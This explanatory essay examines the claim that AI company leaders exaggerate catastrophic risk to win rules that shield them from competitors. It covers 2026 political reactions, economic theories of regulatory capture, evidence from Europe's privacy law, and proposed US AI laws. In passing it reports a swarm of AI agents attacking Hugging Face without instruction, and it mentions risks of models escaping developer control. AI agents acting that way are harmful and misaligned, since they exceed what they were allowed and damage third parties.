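# Political coalitions in the AI risk debate and the claim that industry leaders exaggerate danger to protect their market position

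## What the dispute is about and who takes part

The leaders of the top artificial intelligence companies, above all Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have warned for years that the technology they build could cause a catastrophe, and they have asked governments to regulate it. Critics on the left and right answer that the warnings are good for business. The best-known version of this criticism, the capture claim, is that AI leaders overstate the danger to win rules that protect their market position. The name comes from regulatory capture, economists' term for when lawmakers or regulators serve an industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. The claim was already years old when it became a matter for the president of the United States in September 2026.

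### The week of 8 September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want of them), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Both men also said that current models pose no such threat, as International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, but the line about extinction spread more widely. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that by Wednesday afternoon members of Congress from both parties were also voicing alarm.

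In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow the rate at which its models grow more capable. He wrote that he was convinced because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He did not ask for a halt, but called for outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments. He also mentioned in passing that earlier appeals for regulation had led people to accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture.

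Altman agreed within about a day, and so did Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, in a post that The Indian Express quoted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man agreed to the full plan. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, still found the speed suspicious. He wrote later that month that rivals do not agree that fast unless the deal is good for all of them.

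Donald Trump replied on Monday 14 September. He posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China (Business Standard, *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*). His former AI adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had accused Amodei of regulatory capture the day before. The dispute was still going on after the midterm elections of 3 November. That month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law.

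### A few terms

The "frontier" in Amodei's title is the most capable AI at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Laws set the threshold by computing power, spending or revenue. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch up. That makes them incumbents, firms already established in a market, and the capture claim is mostly about what incumbents do to firms trying to enter.

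Some of those other firms release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with the right hardware can run and alter it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access to the models. This matters for regulation because a developer who has published a model cannot withdraw it and cannot easily take responsibility for what others later do with it.

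Existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, note that researchers who study AI's present harms also use the phrase for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. Coxon and Hubinger meant extinction. Catastrophe is a broader term than either sense, and a person can find a catastrophe plausible but extinction absurd. Amodei's most specific warning in September, for example, was that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is well short of extinction.

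### Three suspicions

Critics who say that AI companies exaggerate the danger may mean any of three things. In late September the Associated Press asked analysts and former insiders what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, and the answers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* included all three.

The capture claim in its strict sense is that executives, by warning of catastrophe, win rules that their competitors cannot afford to follow. Kinzinger's example is Amodei's own first step, the evaluators inside each company. He argues that a giant with lawyers, compliance staff and billions in the bank can absorb that, but a startup cannot. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, likewise told the Associated Press that the top companies were creating "a wall or a moat", but the barrier he describes doesn't require a law. It would arise if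 investors and chip suppliers came to see the biggest laboratories as the safest bet and directed money and computing power to them, leaving smaller firms without.

Other critics see the warnings as advertising. They reason that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, which is likely to attract investors. Kinzinger interprets Altman's years of grim forecasts as a message to every investor on earth that they must not miss the boom. The timing of September's warnings did not reassure these critics, since Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public.

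The remaining suspicion is that talk of existential risk is a distraction. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that it pushes aside present dangers, such as military systems that people already use to kill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and advised Coxon before he resigned, makes a similar complaint from a nearly opposite position, because he does fear extinction. He thinks the companies' talk is draining the political will that might have prevented it.

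None of this was new in 2026. Bristow and her... 

Bristow and colleagues had described all three suspicions two years earlier. They added a fourth, that talk of danger helps companies recruit, since work that might save or end the world sounds important to applicants.

Each suspicion can be true while the others are false. Stocks slipped on the prospect of slower building on the Monday after Amodei's essay. If the warnings frighten investors, they fail as advertising, but Congress could still pass a law that only Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to follow. Congress had not attempted a comprehensive AI statute by that September. If it passes nothing, no federal rule keeps competitors out, but the warnings may still have sold many shares. Attention can also shift from surveillance to extinction without any executive wanting it to. Bristow and colleagues observe that well-meaning academics can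 accidentally serve corporate interests when they talk about existential risk.

The charges of exclusion and distraction are in tension, because in the first, companies want regulation, and in the second, they want to escape it. Someone can still consistently make both, since a company might call loudly for rules on future superhuman machines to avoid rules on the products it sells now. But anyone who makes both charges should be able to name the rules the company wants and the rules it is trying to avoid.

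None of the three establishes whether the danger is real. A firm can gain from warnings about a danger whether or not it exists, and if it does exist, the firm may still propose rules that suit its own interests. An executive can also sincerely believe a warning and profit from it. Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, vouched for his colleagues' sincerity and called their companies irresponsible in the same thread.

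### Two questions and four camps

Much of the dispute is about whether AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe and whether anyone should trust what AI companies propose to do about it.

Amodei and Altman say yes to both, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sided with them in September. The best argument for their position is that the laboratories work with models weeks before the public gets them, as Axios noted, so they are often warning about progress that no one else, including governments, can see.

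Coxon, Kokotajlo and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accept the danger and distrust the companies. Kinzinger does too, though he worries most about the concentration of power. This camp sees the race itself as the problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but he still finds the standard it sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

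Sacks doubts the danger and distrusts the companies. Vice President JD Vance leans the same way. He told reporters that Americans shouldn't be scared of anything, and that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Less expectedly, many researchers who work on bias, surveillance and labour conditions also think uncontrollable AI is too improbable to plan around and deeply distrust the companies that warn of it. Bristow and colleagues quote a 2023 remark by the linguist Emily Bender, one of the best known of these researchers, that elites are unlikely to be harmed by AI unless everyone else is harmed first. The remark is meant to explain why elites prefer to worry about extinction.

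The last combination, that the danger is overblown and the companies can be left to deal with it, has fewer public advocates. The clearest is Jensen Huang, who says there has been too much alarm and that companies can choose to pace themselves. He also has a financial stake, because he runs Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI companies train on and would sell fewer of them if those companies built more slowly. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, comes close to this view. He treats safety as a matter of corporate responsibility and warns against "red tape and hyper regulation", but he has not called the danger imaginary.

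Several people don't fit neatly into the coalitions. Trump's denial of the danger and talk of a conspiracy would seem to align him with Sacks, but he also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. That is close to the opposite of the capture claim, which holds that the rules enrich the firms that ask for them. Musk endorsed Amodei in three words, but it is hard to say what he agreed to. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Shoker's objection is about priorities, so a yes or no to the first question doesn't capture it.

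The word "trust" is also ambiguous, since one can trust a company to restrain itself or trust it to help write the law. Sacks accepts the first kind of trust. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, The Straits Times quoted him telling the laboratories that if their unreleased models are that frightening, he supports their decision to slow down, and they should stop pretending to need permission. Karpf objects to an industry that polices itself and thinks regulation can change what the market rewards. Both men distrust Amodei's plan, but they would agree on hardly any policy.

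### Why left and right do not line up with the camps

In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues reported that the political left and right were each divided over whether to take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. The reactions to Coxon's resignation fit that description. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and one of the most vocal advocates in Washington of beating China, also called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

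Distrust of the companies crosses party lines even more easily, because people can arrive at it for different reasons. Kinzinger describes a progressive who distrusts corporate power and a free-market conservative who distrusts monopolies, both looking at the same few firms. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, applied the capture claim to countries instead of companies when it called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

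The two sides disagree about the remedy. If the companies are using fear to get the rules they want, one response is to pass no rules at all, which is roughly Sacks's position. Another is to write much harsher rules without consulting the companies, which is closer to Sanders's. Suspecting the companies' motives does not settle which response is right, so two politicians can make the same claim about regulatory capture and still vote against each other.

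Party leaders have nevertheless begun to take opposing sides. On the day Trump called the danger a hoax, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said that it was "very real" and that Congress needed to act now. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and many voters were already angry about data centres, electricity bills and jobs.

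## How a safety rule can protect a large firm

Progressives who distrust corporate power and free-market conservatives who distrust monopolies both rely on the idea that a company might want the government to regulate it. Rules cost money to follow, and most firms complain about them, but in the 1970s and 1980s economists worked out the conditions under which a firm should welcome them anyway. Anyone can check whether a particular rule meets those conditions.

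### Why an industry might ask for rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, listed four ways an industry might use the government's power to coerce, which no company has. It might ask for a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers, he wrote, would like to suppress margarine), or price controls that stop its own members from undercutting one another.

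A cash subsidy open to every firm in an industry attracts new firms, which shrinks each firm's share. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He argued that refiners preferred the quota to a direct payment because they would have had to share the payment with every newcomer. He also predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

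Stigler's most detailed case concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. The public had reason to want limits because heavy trucks damage roads, and the railways had reason to want them because they were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, although a given load wears the road equally either way. Stigler then compared the states and found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances (and so had less to fear from trucks), and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result on road quality, though weak for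 six-wheel trucks, suggests that legislators were responding to a real public concern as well as to the railways.

Stigler argues that voters put up with such laws because the cost to each of them is too small to be worth investigating, while the industry has a great deal at stake and will work to replace a legislator who refuses it. Such laws are harder to pass when the people who would pay are few and organised. For example, states with a lot of livestock were slower to license veterinarians, whose customers were mostly livestock farmers. AI rules would also have organised opponents, including Nvidia.

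Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". An essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, cites that sentence as the prime example of his overclaiming. But Stigler also accepted that some rules burden the industry they apply to, and he described his own statistics on occupational licensing as "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

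Stigler also thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The oil quota fits this view, because it gave the smallest refiners import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. This qualification is awkward for critics who say that the biggest AI companies will write the rules for everyone else. Stigler's theory explains how an industry can gain at the public's expense, but it doesn't predict that the largest firms will gain at the expense of the smallest.

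### Baptists and bootleggers

Bruce Yandle came to a similar view while working for the government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability to review proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and were sometimes afraid that he would get rid of them.

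In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle used laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain how a rule can serve both moral and commercial interests. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they profited when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

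The story holds whether or not the Baptists are right about alcohol or know who else supports the law. The investor Marc Andreessen has applied Yandle's labels to AI, but they fit less neatly there, because one person, such as Amodei, can be both bootlegger and Baptist. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude", which seems fair. It explains well why such an alliance forms, but one can form behind a good law as easily as a bad one.

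Yandle's less noticed remarks on regulators bear on how an AI law might turn out. He came to think that regulators try to minimise their own costs instead of society's. They like simple rules that apply to everyone, since these are easier to enforce and look fair. Petrochemical plants, for instance, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have reduced pollution just as much for far less money. A uniform rule can cost two competitors very different amounts, and a large firm can profit from the difference even if nobody designed the rule to help it.

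### When higher costs are good for business

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained when a firm gains from a measure that raises its competitors' costs. They had antitrust cases in mind, but listed product standards and other government regulations among the possible methods.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The small firms decide how much to supply at the going price, and the dominant firm sells to the customers who are left. Its sales are therefore

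x = D(p) − S(p, a)

where p is the price, D is what all customers together want to buy at that price, S is what the small firms supply, and a is the strategy, which could be lobbying for an expensive standard. Its profit is px − C(x, a), or revenue minus costs. If the strategy raises the small firms' costs, they supply less at any given price, so more customers are left for the dominant firm and it can charge more. But its own costs may go up as well. It comes out ahead if, at its original level of sales, the price rises by more than its own average cost per unit.

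Suppose an incumbent sells 100 units at $10 each, and a new safety rule costs it $0.20 a unit. Some of its rivals can't afford to comply and leave the market, and the price rises to $10.50. If the incumbent still sells 100 units, it takes in $50 more, spends $20 more and gains $30. If the rule instead exempts those rivals, they stay, the price remains at $10, and the incumbent loses $20. Its compliance cost is the same in both cases, so whether it should lobby for the rule depends on how the rule affects its rivals.

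The incumbent's gain depends heavily on the assumption that its sales stay the same. If it had been making $4 on each unit, losing seven of its hundred sales would wipe out the gain.

A safety rule that raises rivals' costs can benefit a large firm even if those rivals stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman contrast this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up and then hopes to recover the money. Predatory pricing is risky, and it is expensive for a large firm, which loses money on more units than its victim does. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately.

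How far the price rises depends on how customers and competitors respond. If the dominant firm's sales are fixed, the equation above implies that

price rise = (increase in rivals' marginal cost) × S′ / (S′ + |D′|)

where marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, S′ is the number of extra units the small firms supply when the price goes up by a dollar, and |D′| is the number of units customers stop buying. If S′ is 30 and |D′| is 10, three quarters of the rivals' extra cost ends up in the price. If customers can easily do without the product, |D′| is large, the price hardly moves and the strategy fails. A foreign open-weight model beyond the reach of the law would have much the same effect, because customers could switch to it as soon as domestic prices went up.

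A rule that raises every firm's costs equally can also increase their profits. Salop and Scheffman show that if something already keeps newcomers out and customers have few alternatives, the price may rise by more than the average cost does, so that the whole industry profits. Two AI companies that compete fiercely could therefore both benefit from the same costly rule.

Much of the cost of an AI safety law would probably be fixed, meaning it would not grow with sales. A company pays about the same to hire an auditor or write a safety plan whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost gives a firm that stays in the market no reason to raise its price, but it can make staying or entering unprofitable.

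A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in revenue and 5% from one with $200 million. The larger company would recover the cost if the rule let it raise prices by 0.02% without losing customers. The smaller one might lose any profit it makes. Exempting firms below some threshold removes this problem, but Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms as well.

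*20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman's retrospective with Higgins, is fairly critical of how people have used the theory. It stresses that such a strategy may raise or lower prices, and can even increase the profits of its supposed victims. It also describes how Scheffman began working on the theory as a staff economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. The agency suspected the eight largest oil companies of buying up crude oil to squeeze independent petrol sellers. This was coherent in theory, and the companies' documents were full of worry about the independents and contained hints of plans to shut them out. But the suspicion did not fit the basic facts. The independents were growing and gaining market share, in large part because the big companies were selling them their surplus.

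### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best-studied recent example from a related industry is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It has restricted how firms handle personal data since 25 May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Researchers have used it to test whether a rule with a public purpose and a heavy compliance burden helps the largest firms.

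In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites hire for tasks such as placing advertisements, counting visitors and hosting videos. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly loaded more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to come from a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites were using fewer vendors, and those they kept were more likely to be large.

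| Change from before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all types | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Market concentration, all types | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase in concentration. Unlike in the $10 million example, they could gain without compliance costs bankrupting their smaller competitors, because websites chose to drop those competitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a business worried about legal risk may prefer a large partner that either has a better product or seems better at following the rules. A company choosing an AI supplier under a strict safety law might reason the same way.

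The rebound is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade, so even after returning to the earlier level, they might have been using fewer than they would have without the law. The researchers had no clean control group to test this. Enforcement was also weak. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have stopped worrying. The researchers also did not observe prices, so they can show that large vendors gained share but not that those vendors charged more, which is the step that matters in Salop and Scheffman's theory.

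The increase in concentration itself looks solid. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found an increase. Sites with audiences outside the EU cut their connections to vendors too, even though the law did not bind those sites. A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), concludes that smaller firms are increasingly at a disadvantage, but it relies partly on the same 17% figure and so adds little independent support.

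A study of phone apps produced a much larger estimate and provoked a much angrier argument. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They reported that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the rate of new ones by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as steeply, so the missing apps included some that would have been popular. Using these results in a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps in the long run. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

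Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had deleted many of those apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it later removed those that did not. The number of apps began to fall more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect and had been shrinking at a similar rate before then.

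The comparison with Apple casts serious doubt on the claim that the GDPR eliminated a third of all apps, so it would be unwise to repeat that claim. Other evidence in the paper still holds. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey covered developers who were still in business, so these figures may understate the effect. But a shortage of new apps does not necessarily mean that the biggest firms became more dominant. In *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Kollnig and colleagues found no large change in how tracking companies were distributed across British apps. Google and Facebook dominated tracking both before and after the law.

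### What it would take to prove capture

A firm can benefit from a rule it never asked for, or one it opposed. Even if the GDPR helped Google and Facebook, that wouldn't show that they had captured the European Union. Johnson and colleagues present the concentration as an unintended consequence.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a standard of proof for capture because they thought scholars were diagnosing it too easily. Under their test, someone who alleges capture must give a defensible account of what the public interest requires and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and pursued it effectively enough to be a plausible cause.

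The Texas truck law comes close to passing the test. The public interest was in protecting the roads, but a weight limit that depends on how many railway stations a truck serves has little to do with road damage and a lot to do with railway profits. Stigler considered it beyond dispute that the railways helped make such rules. The increase in concentration after the GDPR fails the test unless someone can show that the large firms pushed for the provisions that helped them.

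AI is a harder case because people disagree about what the public interest is. If advanced models might kill a great many people, strict rules on the companies that build them serve the public interest, whoever lobbied for them. If the danger is imaginary, the same rules impose a burden with no benefit, and the incumbents' support for them looks much worse. Critics therefore need at least a provisional answer on whether the danger is real before they can establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's test.

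### Good rules that help incumbents, and missing rules that help them too

Some rules are worth having even though they favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who gives the example of the American requirement that drug companies prove a new drug safe and effective before they sell it. Large companies can afford the trials much more easily than small ones. Few people would abolish the trials to help small companies, although they might want cheaper trials. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to make banks safer, also had high compliance costs, and many smaller banks disappeared.

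In the example of the 100 units, customers pay the incumbent $50 more, of which $20 goes on safety and $30 is extra profit. Some customers also lose products they preferred, because rivals have left the market. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents, and to whom. Salop and Scheffman consider the firm's profit, the injury to its competitors and the effect on consumers separately, and they allow that consumers can be better off paying more if the measure makes the product more valuable to them. But their accounts cover only buyers and sellers. The main argument for AI safety rules is that an accident could hurt people who never bought anything, so most of the benefit would go to people outside the market those accounts describe.

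The incumbent's $30 is still a reason to look for a better rule. If exempting small firms, or having the government pay for the audits, would prevent nearly as much harm while keeping competitors in the market, the public would have no good reason to pay the extra. But if the exempt firms could cause the same catastrophe, the exemption would defeat the rule's purpose. Which of these is true depends on technical facts that economic analysis can't establish, such as how dangerous a model a small company can build.

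An industry can also use its influence to keep rules weak or prevent them altogether. Yandle cites a study by Roger Faith, Donald Leavens and Robert Tollison, who found that the FTC was less likely to act against a company headquartered in the district of a congressman on a committee that oversaw the agency. These companies benefited because the agency enforced existing rules against them less often, not because a new rule burdened their competitors.

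People who distrust regulation because they fear capture tend to overlook that industry can also capture policy by blocking rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites Stigler in arguing that laws written for new technologies entrench incumbents, and he would leave AI mostly to general principles that courts already apply, such as liability for harm. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, which is plausible, but a company with that much influence could also use it to stop a law it disliked. If the public interest requires a safety rule and the industry's lobbying prevents one, that would be capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, so the test applies to firms that oppose AI rules as well as to firms that ask for them.

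## Which firms the proposed AI rules would burden, and which firms backed them

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license powerful models, but in August 2024 the company opposed a California bill that required no licence. A firm that wanted regulation as a barrier against competitors might take both positions, because the proposals since 2023 differ greatly in who would bear their cost.

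### A licence to build

Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and revoke the licence of a developer that broke the agency's safety standards. He also said that new rules should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects.

He did not say exactly where the threshold should be. A licence differs from most other duties because a developer can't sell a model until the agency approves it. An incumbent can keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a newcomer may have no other product. Stigler expected every powerful industry to seek this control over entry. A high threshold would exempt the many firms that never train a frontier model but still cover the few trying to catch up with OpenAI, which are the competitors OpenAI has most reason to worry about.

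Congress did not enact a licensing law, although the technology industry had plenty of opportunity to shape senators' views. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024, where most of the 21 people who testified came from the industry.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

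Most startups would never have spent that much on training, but the bill could still have raised costs for those that build on open-weight models, which larger companies give away. The shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, but the developer did have to take reasonable care over what others might do with altered versions, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million altering them. If Meta had stopped publishing its Llama models in response, startups that used them for free would have had to pay for a substitute, possibly from OpenAI.

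OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 anyway, which suggests they did not expect it to protect their market position. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain of this. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes this as waffling, which is fair, but Anthropic still supported the bill more than most of its competitors did.

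California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A new bill that met this objection would have had to cover more small firms.

### The laws that states passed

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If the company and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also meet heavier requirements, mainly publishing a detailed safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require an audit or the state's approval.

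Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies meet the state's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements instead.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is close to California's law, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's version would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, but Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this test with the $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law and called for a federal one. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a third state law on frontier developers, SB 315. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get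 about Washington* notes that Anthropic has generally backed state transparency bills while calling for a national standard.

Laws like these change the earlier example of a $10 million fixed cost. A company just above the revenue threshold would pay 2% of its revenue and one with $50 billion would pay 0.02%, so larger companies would still have an advantage. But a company with $200 million in revenue, which would have paid 5% without an exemption, would pay only for the basic duties, and only if it had trained a very large model.

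Two other California bills cover AI auditing and certification. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors register with the state. SB 813, in its original form, would let private organisations certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Certification would be voluntary, but a small firm that couldn't afford it would be more exposed to lawsuits than a certified large competitor. Cautious customers might also prefer the certified supplier, just as websites preferred large vendors after the GDPR.

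### The federal drafts

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that its binding duties would apply to companies that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish a safety plan and undergo private audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that no federal agency could veto a model's release under the draft, so it is far from what Altman asked for in 2023.

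The draft would also bar states from regulating how companies develop models, though states could still regulate how people use AI. This preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would last three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the clause could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

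Anthropic then drafted its own bill, which it had been showing to members of Congress, according to a Politico report of 16 October relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require frontier developers to test their models, disclose the results and have independent evaluators assess the models periodically. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

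The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 has similar thresholds but uses them to decide what a company must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. None of 2026's incidents had caused harm on that scale, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

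Another House bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), counts the theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model as "critical safety incidents", whether or not anyone dies. Bullock wrote on X that Anthropic's draft was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other laboratories had, but was weaker than this competing bill.

One clause in the draft would help Anthropic a great deal. It forbids any other federal department or official from suspending a model. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the draft, officials would have had to persuade a judge that those models might soon cause a catastrophe. The clause would protect OpenAI, Google and any new competitor just as well.

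### Who would pay

Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, an incumbent gains if the price rises by more than its average cost. The table applies this condition to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who must comply | Main duties | Companies' positions | Would the incumbent gain through price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence (2023) | Developers above an unspecified capability level | Obtain a licence, meet safety standards | OpenAI proposed it | Possibly, if it delays firms that are catching up |
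| SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Musk for; Anthropic hesitantly for | Probably not, unless free open-weight models disappear |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act (2025) | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Anthropic for both; OpenAI for RAISE but not fully for SB 53 | No, since most entrants pay little or nothing |
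| Great American AI Act draft (2026) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, private audits | Anthropic against preemption without a "rigorous" law | No, but preemption may save it money |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Frontier developers | Tests, disclosure, outside evaluators | Anthropic wrote it | Unlikely if small firms are exempt, but preemption may save it money |

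Requiring every developer to have a license can drive small competitors out of the market, while duties that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue let smaller companies undercut the incumbents.

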